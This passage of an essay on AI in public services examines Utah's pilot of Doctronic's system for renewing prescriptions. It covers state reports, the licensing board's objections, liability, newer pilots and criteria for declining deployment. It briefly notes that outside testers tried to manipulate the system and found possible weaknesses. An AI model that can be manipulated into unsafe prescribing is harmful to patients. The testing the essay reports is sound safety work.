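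The company may also change the system after the test. Adam Oskowitz, one of its chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious referrals. This might help patients, but the agreement rates would then come from an earlier version of the system.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had also sent it analyses of cases where the system and the physicians disagreed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, none of the reported cases was rated above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned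 to measure most of them in later phases. Even if automatic renewal was safe, the pilot had therefore not shown that it was worthwhile.

### What the critics say

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The state was using the reviewers to defend a project designed to do without them, which is close to what Green warned about. The reply was reasonable for patients in the first phase, and stopping then would have ended the collection of evidence. But the reply did not answer the board's concern about the later phases.

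In other respects, Utah has done much of what Green asks. It published the agreement, consulted outside clinicians, requires monthly reports and can end the pilot at any time. However, the board said it learned of the project only after the system was live, and no elected body had to approve this particular use. The state has since set up a working group with the board. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

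Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, objects in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to judge whether the drug is the cause. But according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A system that asks about side effects every time could do better than that, though probably not better than a careful visit. The proposal also notes that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least some areas, so many patients would otherwise wait or go without.

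Liability is fairly clear on paper. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, the company must have malpractice insurance or insure itself, and patients can still sue. But the state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber. In the later phases, that physician may never have seen the case, so patients can tell from the name who is formally responsible but not whether a doctor made a judgement. Courts may also have to decide what counts as negligence when software makes the decision.

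In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. In one, a system from Nolla Health will prescribe medicines for mild to moderate acne, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Unlike a system that renews prescriptions, it will start treatment, so it will have no earlier physician's decision to rely on. The state has limited the risk by allowing only treatments applied to the skin, such as creams. Even so, success with renewals would be little evidence that a system can diagnose.

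### When not to deploy

Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm only if people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. The same applies to any deployer who argues that an application is safe because of a reviewer whose catch rate nobody has measured. If the net-benefit rule gives a negative result at the measured catch rate, the deployer should keep the application off unless another safeguard makes up the difference.

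The case for refusing to deploy an application is strongest where an error can do severe and permanent harm before anyone notices it. It is stronger still if nobody can establish the right answer even afterwards, because the deployer then can't use planted errors, audits or test questions to find out how well the system works. The case is also strong where the people affected are unlikely to recognise a mistake, or where the decision depends on circumstances the system can't learn about. A deployer may be able to manage one of these conditions, but has few ways left to protect people when several apply.

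The benefits office could apply this to parts of its chatbot. It has little reason to withhold answers about opening hours or which form to use. But a user may ask whether to withdraw an appeal. If the deadline for appealing has passed, a user who follows wrong advice could lose the benefit for good. Neither a protected claim date nor a table of official amounts would help, so the chatbot should refuse to advise and connect the user to a caseworker. If no caseworker is available, the chatbot should still refuse and tell the user not to withdraw the appeal before getting advice.

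If an agency refuses to deploy a model, people may wait longer or get no answer at all. But as Green points out, an agency that rejects an algorithm doesn't have to leave everything as it was. The office could shorten the claim form, publish a simple calculator or hire more people to answer the phone. It could also decide which test results would make it reconsider, and run each new model on the same questions.
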